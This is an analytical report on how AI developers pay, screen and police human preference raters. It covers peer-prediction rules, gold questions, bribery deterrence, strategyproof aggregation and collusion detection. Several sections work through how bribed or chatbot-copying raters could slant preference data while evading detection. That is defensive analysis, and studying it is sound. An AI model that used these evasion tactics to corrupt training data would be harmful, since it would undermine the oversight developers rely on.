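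Later tests had better results. Radanovic and colleagues (2016) used a peer prediction rule to award extra credit to students who graded each other's quizzes in an artificial intelligence course at the Swiss university EPFL. Those students graded more accurately than students rewarded in other ways. Timko and colleagues (2023) tested a version of the rule on online workers who answered questions about themselves. According to the review, both studies found small but significant improvements, though it is unclear whether participants understood the rule.

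An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), also described in the review, tested effort more directly. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the "true" one. They could improve their guess by drawing marbles from that box, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. One group received flat pay, another placed bets that depended on other participants' answers, and a third bet on the correct answer. The researchers explained the payments fully and didn't suggest that honesty was best. People who bet on others' answers did more of the extra tasks than those on flat pay, but fewer than those who bet on the truth. A separate study of a very similar payment rule found no improvement in honesty over flat pay.

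In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) also tested peer prediction on a live opinion platform and found that it performed about as well as prediction markets.

Evidence for the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than predicted, is harder to interpret because most experiments told participants that honesty would earn them the most. In one by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people asked how much they would hypothetically donate said 77% of their earnings on average, while people whose donations were real gave 44%. A third group, also asked hypothetically but told that honesty paid best, said 47%. The instruction alone might have produced the lower figure, whatever the scoring formula. The review also calls such instructions potentially deceptive, because honesty pays best only if everyone else is honest and the theory's other assumptions hold.

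The experiments suggest that peer prediction can increase effort when people work separately and honest answers take some work. The later tests mainly measured effort and accuracy, and weren't designed to test whether a group that could communicate would beat the rule. The Halloween game is still the best evidence on coordination, and it shows that people can find a profitable pattern within a few minutes.

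### Do the payments reward good work?

A payment rule can create good incentives on average and still treat individuals unfairly. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) asked how well each person's payment reflects the quality of their reports. They point out that a student who earned a B would not accept an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F in place of that grade.

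The researchers simulated a class in which each student graded four classmates' work on each assignment from 0 to 10. The simulated graders differed in bias and effort, and the researchers knew the true grades. They repeated the tests on about 10,900 real peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University.

Most peer prediction rules measured quality less well than simple methods, such as scoring graders by how far they were from the average grade. But the methods that measured quality best were also very easy to manipulate. Without major changes to the set-up, Kong's rule would have paid every student zero, because it needs more data per person than a class provides. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes (2016) had already simulated several rules on three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX. Burrell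 and Schoenebeck cite this work as evidence that some of the theory's assumptions probably fail in peer grading, especially on scales with many grades.

The most successful fix added a statistical model of how people grade, including each grader's bias and reliability. In some cases this improved both fairness and resistance to manipulation. Burrell and Schoenebeck also argue that reducing the number of trusted checks isn't the only reason to use peer prediction, so the results of Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown don't rule it out. But Burrell and Schoenebeck didn't test signals that graders can observe with little effort, and they assumed honest reporting when they measured fairness.

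When raters' work is measured poorly, pay is less fair and collusion becomes more attractive. A careful rater who loses pay through bad luck may prefer to join a coalition whose members reliably agree, even if its average pay is no higher.

### Chatbots as a shared signal

A chatbot gives raters a better cheap signal than length does, because its choices usually have something to do with quality.

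Suppose a chatbot is right 75% of the time, like the raters, and always gives the same verdict on the same pair of responses. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a rater who copies it earns 0.08 when matched with an honest rater, the same as an honest rater would. Two copiers matched together earn 0.455 each. A lone copier therefore loses no pay and saves effort, and copying becomes more profitable as more raters do it. The share of raters needed to make collusion profitable, which was 14% for length, is zero for copying this chatbot. Even if the chatbot is right only 65% of the time, copying earns more than honest rating once about 7% of raters do it.

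The 2025 rule by Zhang, Pang and colleagues addresses this by having the vendor run a chatbot too and reward only the agreement that the chatbot's answers don't explain. The vendor could correct for length in the same way, by comparing raters separately on pairs where the longer answer comes first and pairs where it comes second. The length coalition would then earn zero, while honest raters would still earn 0.08 if length is unrelated to quality. But the vendor can make these corrections only if it knows which signal the raters are using.

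Chatbots pose the same difficulty. In the researchers' tests, GPT-4's labels had more in common with an expert's than another expert's did, until the vendor corrected for the labels from a separate run of GPT-4. When the vendor and the copiers used different models, the correction often left much of the copiers' agreement with human raters in place. Some agreement remained even when they used the same model, because a third run doesn't fully capture what two runs have in common.

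The researchers then tested the rule on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced up to a fifth of the raters with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, and added others who guessed or mostly gave the most common answer. They measured how often a randomly chosen honest rater would outscore a randomly chosen cheat. On average, this happened 85% of the time under the new rule and 70% under ordinary correlated agreement. In the worst tenth of the mixtures of raters, the figure was 77% or lower for the new rule and 43% or lower for the older one, which is worse than chance. The advantage was much smaller on social media comments that people had labelled for toxicity, at 91% against 89%.

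The vendor could usually beat the older rule by running the chatbot on only half the questions. But the tests used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small models, all far weaker than today's. As chatbots improve, their answers account for more of the agreement between honest raters, which leaves less for the rule to reward. In the running example, allowing for a chatbot that is right 75% of the time lowers an honest rater's average score from 0.08 to 0.066. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the score falls to 0.037, and the vendor has to more than double its multiplier to pay for the same effort.

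## Payment contracts and aggregation rules for preference data

A vendor can pay raters according to checks by people it trusts, instead of comparing raters with one another. It can also combine labels using a rule that limits how much one rater can change the outcome, which helps even against raters who care more about the outcome than about their pay.

### Paying for effort the developer can't see

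Liu and colleagues model a rater who judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Careful work is tiring, so the rater weighs it against the pay. The developer can't see η, only how often the rater agrees with an expert on a sample of n pairs. The probability of agreement on each is

(1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how much a check reveals. It is 1 if careful raters always agree with the expert, and 0 if they agree only by chance.

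Suppose careful raters agree with the expert on 75% of pairs, so c is 0.5. A rater who takes care on only 80% of pairs then agrees on 70% overall. Telling this rater apart from one who is always careful takes about 520 checks, with a 10% chance of error either way. Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checks on three of the four preference datasets they examined. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, the experts would be redoing much of the work, and the vendor could hire them as raters instead.

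One proposal is to show raters some pairs twice and check whether their answers match. If careful raters repeat their own verdict 95% of the time, about 65 repeated pairs are enough to tell the same two raters apart without an expert.

Screening raters for consistency catches those who answer at random but little else. A rater who always picks the longer answer, or always favours a sponsor's laptop, is perfectly consistent and looks more reliable than an honest colleague. Screening can also change the verdicts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from preference data, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They regard much of the inconsistency as noise but also found that it leans in particular directions, so a vendor that screens this way may be removing a point of view along with careless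 answers.

A vendor can pay raters in proportion to their average check result, or pay a fixed bonus to everyone above a cutoff. Either way, the developer pays more than it would if it could observe effort, because raters who dislike risk want extra pay for the chance that an unlucky sample lowers their earnings. Liu and colleagues proved that with n checks, this extra cost shrinks like 1/n under proportional pay, the fastest rate possible under any contract, but only like 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the extra cost by about 75% with proportional pay and 56% with a bonus. The bonus does worse because raters who are well above the cutoff reduce their effort until they are only just above it, and some then miss it through bad luck.

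The guarantee covers individual raters who shirk. As with any expert check, a coalition of raters gains nothing by giving matching answers. Liu and colleagues assume that raters are careless at worst, so their results don't cover bribed raters.

### What makes a good gold question

Gold questions are cheaper than fresh expert checks because the vendor can reuse them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for them. Each should have a clear answer, because a careful rater does no better than a guesser on a toss-up. Each should also resemble the ordinary questions, or raters will take care only on the gold ones. The paper recommends using between a few dozen and 100 gold questions, partly because raters who compare notes can recognise a smaller set more easily.

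To find suitable pairs, they run an existing reward model over the data and keep the pairs it is most confident about, which experts can then review. On most of six datasets, the reward model agreed with the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth, so the answer key still contains some errors. A careful rater who agrees with the key 95% of the time would match it on all 50 gold questions only 8% of the time, so the vendor shouldn't demand a perfect score.

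The two requirements are in tension, since a pair with an obvious winner tends to stand out. Choosing pairs with a reward model also favours raters whose choices match that model's, including any who paste the pairs into a chatbot.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their realistic gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid studies. They compared them with a common survey check, a question containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option". They split people into those who got every check right and those who missed at least one, then compared the two groups' accuracy on the other questions. The gap was larger with the gold questions, so these better separated careful raters from careless ones. The researchers also conclude that the questions influenced how people behaved, but such a gap could arise even if nobody tried harder.

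Gold questions hardly hinder a bribed rater, who can answer the clear-cut pairs honestly and slant only the close ones.

### Making a bribe unprofitable

To deter a bribe, the vendor needs

d × L > b

where b is the bribe for one label, d is the extra chance of dismissal from slanting it, and L is the future pay the rater would lose. In the earlier example L was $3,000 and d was 1 in 1,000, which deters bribes below $3.

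The vendor can raise d by having an expert check a random share r of labels after raters submit them. The expert disagrees with 25% of honest labels and 75% of reversed ones, so a single disagreement proves nothing. Suppose each disagreement leads the vendor to review the rater's other labels on the same subject, and that such a review exposes a bribed rater 10% of the time. The expected penalty for a slanted label is then

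r × 0.75 × 0.10 × $3,000 = r × $225

Checking 5% of labels deters bribes up to $11.25. If a buyer offers $20, the vendor has to check 8.9% of labels or raise the rater's potential loss to $5,333. If dismissal costs the rater ten weeks' income, raising the loss would take a bonus of about $233 a week on top of a $300 wage. Checking more labels is much cheaper. For a rater who produces 200 labels a week, it would take about eight more checks, which cost $39 if an expert earns $50 an hour and judges ten pairs an hour. The reviews would add to this cost.

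Wrongful dismissals limit how far the vendor can rely on checking and firing raters. At a checking rate of 8.9%, an honest rater faces about 220 reviews in a 50-week year. If one review in 1,000 wrongly ends in dismissal, one honest rater in five loses the job within the year. This risk also makes the job worth less, which weakens the threat of losing it.

Bonuses for matching the expert do little to deter bribery without the threat of dismissal. Reversing a label lowers the chance of a match from 75% to 25%, so if the expert checks 5% of labels, the bonus has to exceed $120 per match to deter a bribe of $3 per label. At $120, honest raters would collect an average of $4.50 per label in bonuses, three times their wage. A bonus just large enough to make raters read the answers is therefore much too small to stop a determined buyer.

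Someone who bought an account for $25 has even less to lose. With 8.9% of labels checked, the expected penalty is 17 cents a label. The vendor could hold back some of each account's earnings until later checks are complete, but it would have to withhold $450 to deter a buyer who values each label at $3. Honest raters would also have to wait for that money, which is a week and a half's pay.

These penalties apply to members of a coalition as much as to lone raters, provided the buyer hasn't also bribed the expert.

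### Judging unpaid users by which model they prefer

A developer that collects feedback from ordinary users can't dismiss them, and it can't plant gold questions because users write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often than careless ones do. If attentive people choose it with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

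1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

The developer estimates η from each user's record and discards labels from the least attentive users. Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who gave 50 labels each, with a reward model standing in for human judgement. They kept the top 80% of users and trained a model on their labels with DPO. In the main tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original by one to six percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, filtering didn't help, because attentive and careless users both chose each side half the time.

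A buyer who targets one subject would almost certainly go undetected. In one of Cai and Li's tests, μ is 74% for a pair of models, so an attentive user picks the stronger model's answer about 37 times in 50, give or take three. Suppose one of the 50 questions is about laptops, the user always votes for the sponsor's brand, and either model is equally likely to favour it. The expected count falls from 37.0 to 36.8, and the developer would need more than 30,000 labels from this user to notice the change.

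The method doesn't detect the buyer because it assigns each user a single attentiveness score for all prompts. Cai and Li suggest letting the score vary with the prompt. On laptop questions alone, the bribed user would choose the stronger model 50% of the time instead of 74%, and about 25 laptop labels would be enough to detect the difference with a 10% chance of error either way. But few people ask a chatbot 25 questions about laptops, and an honest fan of the brand would produce the same pattern of labels. The developer could also mistake attentive users for careless ones if those users mostly ask about subjects on which the two models are equally good. The method identifies careless individuals but offers no guarantee against coalitions or bribes.

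### Averages, caps and medians

Checks and payments won't stop every slanted label, so the method of merging labels matters too. Suppose five raters compare answers A and B on a scale from +3 (A much better) to −3 (B much better). Their honest ratings are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. A buyer who wants B to win bribes the two raters who would have said 2, then one who would have said 1, and each reports −3.

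The vendor could take a plain average, a weighted average that gives double weight to the two raters with the best records, or the median. It could also cap every rating at one point in either direction before averaging. We assume the buyer first approaches the two raters with the best records.

| Raters bribed | Average | Weighted average | Capped average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.86 | 1.0 | 2 |
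| One | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Two | −0.2 | −1.00 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Three | −1.0 | −1.57 | −0.2 | −3 |

Two bribes are enough to reverse the average, and they reverse the weighted average by a wider margin. The cap and the median still favour A after two bribes but fail after three. Weighting would have helped if the bribed raters had had poor records. If the vendor had counted those two at half weight and everyone else at full weight, the result would have been +0.5.

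Caps and medians reduce accuracy when everyone is honest. If two raters say 3 and three say −1, the average is 0.6 in A's favour, but the median is −1 and the capped average is −0.2. Under both rules, the majority's weak preference outweighs the minority's strong one. Neither rule changes which option wins when raters can only choose A or B, since each rating already counts for one point and the median is the majority's choice.

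### Rules under which exaggeration doesn't pay

A rater who cares how the chatbot behaves can gain by exaggerating even without a bribe. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. One values only depth and the other only warmth (labels added here). Answer A has 0.5 of each, and answer B has 0.75 of depth and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75, and the first rater gets 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like depth, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater then gets 0.75 and the second gets nothing.

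An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, such a rule with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the benefit that the best possible model would have provided. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that if a deterministic rule can produce three or more outcomes and nobody can manipulate it, one voter must decide everything. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all of them value a compromise at 0.99. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total, but a rule that follows one rater would choose that rater's favourite, which is worth only about 1 in total.

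They avoid this result by assuming that the developer can adjust each quality of the answers independently, so an answer can gain depth without losing warmth. Their method uses each rater's labels to estimate how much that rater values each quality, then takes the median across raters for each quality. It chooses the model that does best under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. Because the estimates are imperfect, a rater can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per rater.

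The method needs a lot of data from each rater. Ignoring constants, the guarantee on the model's quality means little unless the number of labels per rater is much larger than k² times the number of qualities, where k is the number of raters. For 20 raters and ten qualities, that threshold is 4,000 labels each. For NVIDIA's 6,400 raters and the same ten qualities, it is more than 400 million each, but those raters supplied only about 20 to 30 each on average. The method might do better in practice than its guarantee, but it suits a small, stable team much better than a large pool.

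*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) starts from preferences the developer has already estimated and describes two strategyproof rules. One holds a separate vote on each question the model will face and ignores how strongly people feel. The other picks a rater at random and follows that person's preferences. Raters gain nothing by exaggerating under the random rule, because a rater's report counts only when that rater decides everything. A buyer who controls 1% of the raters would have a 1% chance of deciding the outcome.

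These guarantees cover individuals acting alone. When each proposal is voted on separately, a coalition can trade votes. Suppose Ann badly wants more jokes, Ben badly wants longer answers, and each mildly dislikes the other's proposal. Carl mildly dislikes both. If all three vote honestly, both proposals lose by two votes to one. If Ann and Ben vote for each other's proposals, both pass, leaving Ann and Ben better off and Carl worse off.

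The guarantees don't prevent bribery either, since they assume that raters care only about the model. But if a buyer pays a rater according to how the finished model treats a brand, the rater can do no better than report as a sincere fan of that brand would, which limits the rater's influence to that of a sincere fan.

### Adjusting weights as results come in

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, let a rater's weight depend on how well they predict customers' reactions. In each round, raters report the probability that customers will prefer answer A. The developer releases the model, observes which answers customers preferred, and updates every weight:

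new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α sets how quickly the weights change. A rater who thinks the probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Honesty therefore preserves the most weight, and over time the combined forecast does almost as well as the best rater's. Hao and Duan proved that plain averaging and the median don't achieve this. They tested the method only on randomly generated preferences.

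Hao and Duan's finding that the median encourages lying seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, but the two teams assume different motives. In Hao and Duan's model, raters want influence for its own sake, so under the median they all try to guess the middle answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters want a particular kind of chatbot, which they can't get by misreporting their opinions. A vendor that chooses a rule for one motive may be unprotected against the other.

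A bribed rater has both motives, and can keep most of their influence by being honest about everything else. Suppose customers prefer the better answer 75% of the time and honest raters know this. An honest rater's average squared error is then 0.1875. On 2% of all pairs, a bribed rater claims to be certain that the sponsor's brand is the better answer when it is the worse one, and they are honest on the rest. This raises their error only to 0.199. With the α that Hao and Duan recommend for 100 raters and 100 rounds, the bribed rater still has 79% of an honest colleague's weight after the last round, nearly two years later if each round takes a week.

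### Charging groups for their influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that share one model and pay for its training, such as departments of a company. Each group reports its size and submits a reward model that describes its preferences. Without charges, a group nearly always benefits from exaggerating. Sun and colleagues adapt the VCG payment, a standard remedy from auction theory that charges each group for the loss it causes the others.

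Suppose a sales department values model X at $50,000 more than model Y, while the legal and support departments prefer Y by $20,000 and $15,000. X wins, and sales pays $35,000, the total the other two departments lose. If X were worth only $30,000 more to sales, sales could still win by claiming $50,000, but it would pay $35,000 for a $30,000 gain.

In tests on Llama 2 7B, two simulated groups had different preferences, such as for harmlessness and humour. A group that exaggerated its preferences got a model it liked better, but the increase in its charge outweighed the benefit, so groups did best by reporting honestly in every case. Calculating the exact charges takes an extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that need less computation, such as reusing versions of the model saved during training, but these weaken the guarantee that honesty is the best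 strategy.

The scheme suits customers better than raters, who work for wages and can't be expected to pay to influence the result. Its guarantee also holds only when each group acts alone. If legal and support each claim that Y is worth $60,000 more, Y wins by $120,000 to $50,000. Y would still have won if either department had stayed out, so neither pays anything. An outsider who wanted Y could bribe both departments to make these claims and would have no charges to cover on top of the bribes.

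## Detecting coordinated and purchased ratings

Payment rules and medians limit what a coalition can gain, but a vendor that can identify the coalition can discard its labels. The vendor can look for signs of collusion in the labels and in account records such as login times and payment details. But friends, specialists and people with a shared background can leave much the same signs without doing anything wrong.

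### Why shared mistakes say more than shared right answers

Two honest raters often agree because one answer is better and both notice, but this doesn't explain why they would make the same mistakes.

Suppose honest raters are right 75% of the time and err independently. Two of them will both be right on 56% of items and both wrong on 6%. If one copies the other, they will both be right on 75% and both wrong on 25%. Copying therefore makes a shared correct answer 1.3 times as likely and a shared mistake four times as likely, so one shared mistake is almost as strong evidence of copying as five shared correct answers.

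Suppose an expert has checked 20 two-way comparisons. Dana and Eli each get 19 right and miss different ones, so they agree on 18. Farah and Gus each get 15 right and also agree on 18, but four of those 18 are shared mistakes. Both pairs score 90% on an agreement check. But if Farah and Gus had each made their five mistakes independently, they would share 1.25 mistakes on average, and would share four or more only about once in 200 cases.

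But some items mislead most raters. If five of the 20 fool 80% of honest raters and the rest fool one in 15, honest raters still make five mistakes each on average, but any two of them now share an average of 3.3. Four shared mistakes would then be very little evidence of collusion. The vendor should give the most weight to shared mistakes that few other raters made.

The number of pairs the vendor searches also matters. NVIDIA's 6,400 raters form about 20 million pairs. If all the raters had judged the same 20 items, a 1 in 200 coincidence would turn up in about 100,000 pairs. A vendor searching the whole pool needs a much stricter threshold, or some other reason to suspect a particular pair.

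In practice, most pairs of raters have no items in common. If the vendor randomly assigns five of 6,400 raters to each of 40,000 comparisons, only about one pair in 50 will share a comparison. So random assignment keeps colluders apart but also removes much of the data that could expose them. The vendor can create overlap by sending the same checked items to many people, but raters who compare notes may recognise them.

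### Devices, timing and choice of tasks

Accounts that share a login device and a bank account for pay probably belong to one person or household. This is good evidence of who controls the accounts, but it doesn't show whether the labels are slanted. Activity at the same times is weaker evidence, since raters in the same time zone may have received the same batch of work.

Overlap between the tasks two raters complete can help reveal coordination only when raters choose their own tasks, as OpenAI's contractors do. Two people who each picked 50 of 5,000 tasks at random would share half a task on average, so ten in common would need an explanation. Researchers have used this kind of overlap to find groups of fake reviewers on Amazon and Google's Play Store, according to the survey *Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media* (2020). In some of the datasets it covers, human annotators decided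 which reviewers looked fake, so a detector's score on those datasets partly measures agreement with the annotators.

Specialists often choose the same work for honest reasons. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) studies this problem at academic conferences, where reviewers bid on papers they want to review and colluders can bid on each other's. The researchers had no known colluders to study, so they planted artificial rings of various sizes and densities in bidding data. They also examined the sizes and densities of honest groups already in the data. A detector that uses only bids will struggle to distinguish a ring from an honest group that is just as large and tightly linked.

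A sudden shift in ratings on one subject may be the best sign of purchased influence. In the earlier example, a buyer who paid for 34 of the 100 labels on one laptop lowered answer A's share from 75% to about 50%. Chance would almost never produce so large a drop. A vendor that tracked its labels by subject could notice the drop without knowing which raters were responsible, although a price cut or a new version of the laptop might also explain it.

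The same test is much weaker when applied to a single rater. A rater who sees a laptop question every 12 working days needs about half a year to answer ten. If honest raters favour the sponsor's brand half the time, about six out of 6,400 would pick it ten times out of ten by chance, and raters who really prefer the brand would add to that number.

### Raters who confessed

Researchers can rarely test detectors on real collusion because colluders seldom admit to it. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, obtained data from an e-commerce company that had asked 123 people to complete 20 rating tasks on a scale from 1 to 10. Of these people, 36 had confessed to colluding. They belonged to about six groups of two to 11 members, and copied each other's ratings with small changes.

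The detection program subtracts each task's average rating from each person's rating, so two people don't look coordinated just because they both like a popular product. If one product averages 8 and another averages 5, someone who rates them 9 and 3 has departures from the average of +1 and −2. The program flags two raters when the cosine similarity of their departures exceeds 0.85, where 1 means that they follow exactly the same pattern. Shared departures can suggest coordination, as shared mistakes did in the example of Farah and Gus, and they are useful for opinions because opinions have no answer key.

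The program classified 93.5% of the raters correctly. It caught 94.74% of the colluders, and 85.71% of the people it flagged were colluders. These percentages correspond to catching 36 of 38 colluders and wrongly flagging 6 of 85 honest raters (about 7%), though 38 is two more than the number who confessed. Some of the six may also have been colluders who did not confess.

In simulations, accuracy reached 99% once each rater had completed at least 25 tasks. But the simulated honest raters shared no tastes beyond each product's general popularity, which made them easier to tell apart from copiers than real people would be.

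The researchers also found that copying shifted a task's average rating by a median of 5.33% and by as much as 17.94%. Counting each detected group as a single rater reduced the median shift to 0.70% and the largest to 2.85%. This remedy suits uncertain evidence because if the program wrongly groups two honest raters, they lose some influence but keep their jobs.

The study is about people who copied to save effort. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues expected paid promoters to behave differently, rating most products near the average and giving extreme ratings to a few targets. Two bribed raters who coordinate on 2% of their items would look unrelated on the other 98%, so the program would probably miss them. It may also flag accurate raters when the questions have objectively correct answers.

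### Telling the honest group from the other one

Many methods for merging labels estimate how reliable each rater is and weight the labels accordingly. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that colluders are especially damaging to methods that assume raters err independently, because these methods can treat coordinated answers as accurate. Lazy raters are easier to find. They answer without looking, so they give the same mix of answers whatever the correct answer is, and checking a few dozen of their answers will usually reveal this.

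*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) uses the correlations between raters to divide them into two groups. The correlations don't show which group is honest, so the method needs either one rater the vendor trusts or the assumption that most raters are honest. That assumption could fail in a small specialist pool where one person runs 40 accounts, or in a large pool where most raters consult the same chatbot. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang) tries to detect collusion and infer the true labels at the same time.

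A vendor that suspects collusion can also act without accusing anyone. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a method that estimates the probability of collusion from people's past work on the same tasks, then recommends teams whose members are unlikely to collude. A rating vendor could use such estimates to avoid giving the same comparison to two people who might be in contact.

### When most of the people flagged are innocent

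Suppose a detector catches 95% of colluders and wrongly flags 5% of honest raters. In a pool of 10,000, its results depend heavily on how common collusion is:

| Raters who collude | Colluders flagged | Honest raters flagged | Colluders among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,850 | 350 | 89% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

If 2% of raters collude, a vendor that dismissed everyone flagged would dismiss 490 honest people to remove 190 colluders. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' program looked better partly because about 30% of their raters had colluded. If 2% had colluded and the program's error rates stayed the same, only a little over one in five of the people it flagged would be colluders.

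At that base rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% for 90% of the flagged raters to be colluders. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, 88% of the raters who failed both would be colluders. A check of devices or a fresh expert review would add more information than a second measure of agreement, which would probably flag the same honest friends again.

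False alarms affect some groups of honest raters more than others. Suppose four of the 20 checked items depend on whether a phrase is rude, and the phrase is harmless in one regional dialect. Two honest speakers of that dialect will both "miss" those four. If each makes one other mistake, their records will match Farah and Gus's. Removing such raters can change the data substantially. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out raters they judged highly inconsistent, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, in addition to the reversed verdicts on harm described earlier.

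### Reading a rater's comments for signs of AI

According to Cox, the guidance for OpenAI projects rules out AI detectors as unreliable, so reviewers look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation (such as too many em dashes), and work submitted suspiciously fast. They must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue.

Suppose a detector of chatbot-written text wrongly flags 1% of the comments raters write themselves. An honest rater who writes 200 comments a week would have an 87% chance of at least one false flag that week, so a single flag should never decide a case. The total number of flags is more informative. An honest rater would average two flags in 200 comments, while someone who used a chatbot for half the comments would average 51 if the detector caught half of the chatbot-written ones.

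Checking more comments doesn't help when the detector's errors concentrate on particular people. If someone's natural style resembles a chatbot's and the detector flags 20% of their 200 comments a week, they will collect about 40 flags a week without ever using a chatbot. Human reviewers who look for em dashes can make the same mistake.

AI use may be common enough to make accusations of it more accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models on a summarising task. At that rate, a detector that catches 95% of AI users and wrongly flags 5% of other workers would be right about 93% of the people it flags. Summarising is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, so the rate in rating work may be much lower. One contractor told Cox that when colleagues post an example and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes.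 But colleagues post only examples that already look suspicious, and the answers could be wrong.

Methods that analyze text don't help when raters only click on the better answer. Zhang and colleagues' method compares labels instead, but in their tests it ranked a cheat above an honest rater about one time in seven. That is accurate enough to help decide whose work to examine, but not to justify dismissing someone.

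The OpenAI guidance also tells reviewers not to explain why they suspect someone, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. The concern is reasonable, but an honest rater can't rebut a charge without knowing the reasons for it, and some people will lose work through errors that nobody corrects. To protect honest raters without revealing the signs, a vendor could have a second reviewer examine the evidence without seeing the first verdict, or have the rater do a few tasks under supervision.

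### What Steemit's records show and a vendor's don't

Vote selling on Steemit was easy to find because researchers could match public payments to votes. Rating vendors hold a different set of records:

| Evidence | Researchers studying Steemit | Rating vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from buyer to voter | Public | Hidden |
| Sellers' adverts | Public | Public for some accounts, absent for private bribes |
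| How each account voted | Public | Available to the vendor |
| Devices and identity documents | Unavailable | Available |
| Known answers | None | Gold questions and expert reviews |

When payments don't reveal a bot, detection on Steemit is much less certain. *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2020) looked for accounts that published posts automatically. The main clue was how closely an account's posts followed a fixed form. Detection using these text features achieved an F1 score of about 84 out of 100. A detector would get that score if it caught 84% of the bots and 84% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Spam was a poor clue, since 12 of the 14 spammers found in the study appeared to be human.

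A vendor can detect one person behind many accounts more easily than Steemit's researchers can, because it has information about devices and identity. But it would find bribes harder to detect than they do, because it would have to learn about a private payment between two other people.

### Identity checks and the complaints against Outlier

AlgorithmWatch documented a trade in rented accounts, which gives vendors a good reason to repeat their identity checks, for instance by asking people for a new photo of their face. The drawback is that many honest people have to submit to these checks too.

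The privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier on 27 October 2026 under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Each complaint concerns one worker. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb's description of the complaints, puts the platform's workforce at more than 900,000. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that noyb objects to trackers on workers' devices, repeated biometric checks by the verification company Persona, and Scale's alleged failure to answer requests for personal data.

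EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) describes the French complaint alleging that a tracking tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. A Dutch worker's network records from May 2026 allegedly showed connections to trackers from LinkedIn, Google and others. Reuters counted up to 19 trackers in the filings it reviewed.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" on 28 October. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said a separate tool, which records time and screen activity on some projects, runs only if contributors turn it on. No regulator had ruled by then. Scale has no main office in the EU, so the cases went to authorities in four countries instead of one lead regulator.

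These tools differ in how much they help catch fraud. Face checks are directly relevant to detecting rented accounts. Records of typing and cursor movement could show whether a rater pasted in text or scrolled through both answers. The benefit of LinkedIn's tracker is less clear, so a vendor could probably drop some of this tracking without weakening its fraud checks.

Face checks produce false alarms too. If a check wrongly rejected one honest person in 1,000 and Outlier ran it monthly on 900,000 people, about 900 honest workers a month would need another way to prove who they were.

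### Influence that leaves no usable trace

A bribed rater who slants only close comparisons on a rare subject is almost impossible to detect from labels alone. When two responses are about equally good, an honest rater would pick the one favoring the sponsor's brand half the time, and a sincere fan of the brand would pick it every time. An outsider could also encourage such fans to apply for rating work. Their labels would all be honest, and the vendor would not see any payment.

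Questioning suspected raters is unlikely to help much. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which people judged text and some of their recorded preferences were secretly switched to the other answer. They failed to notice 91% of the switches. An honest rater may therefore defend a label they never gave, so a convincing explanation doesn't prove that a label was sincere.

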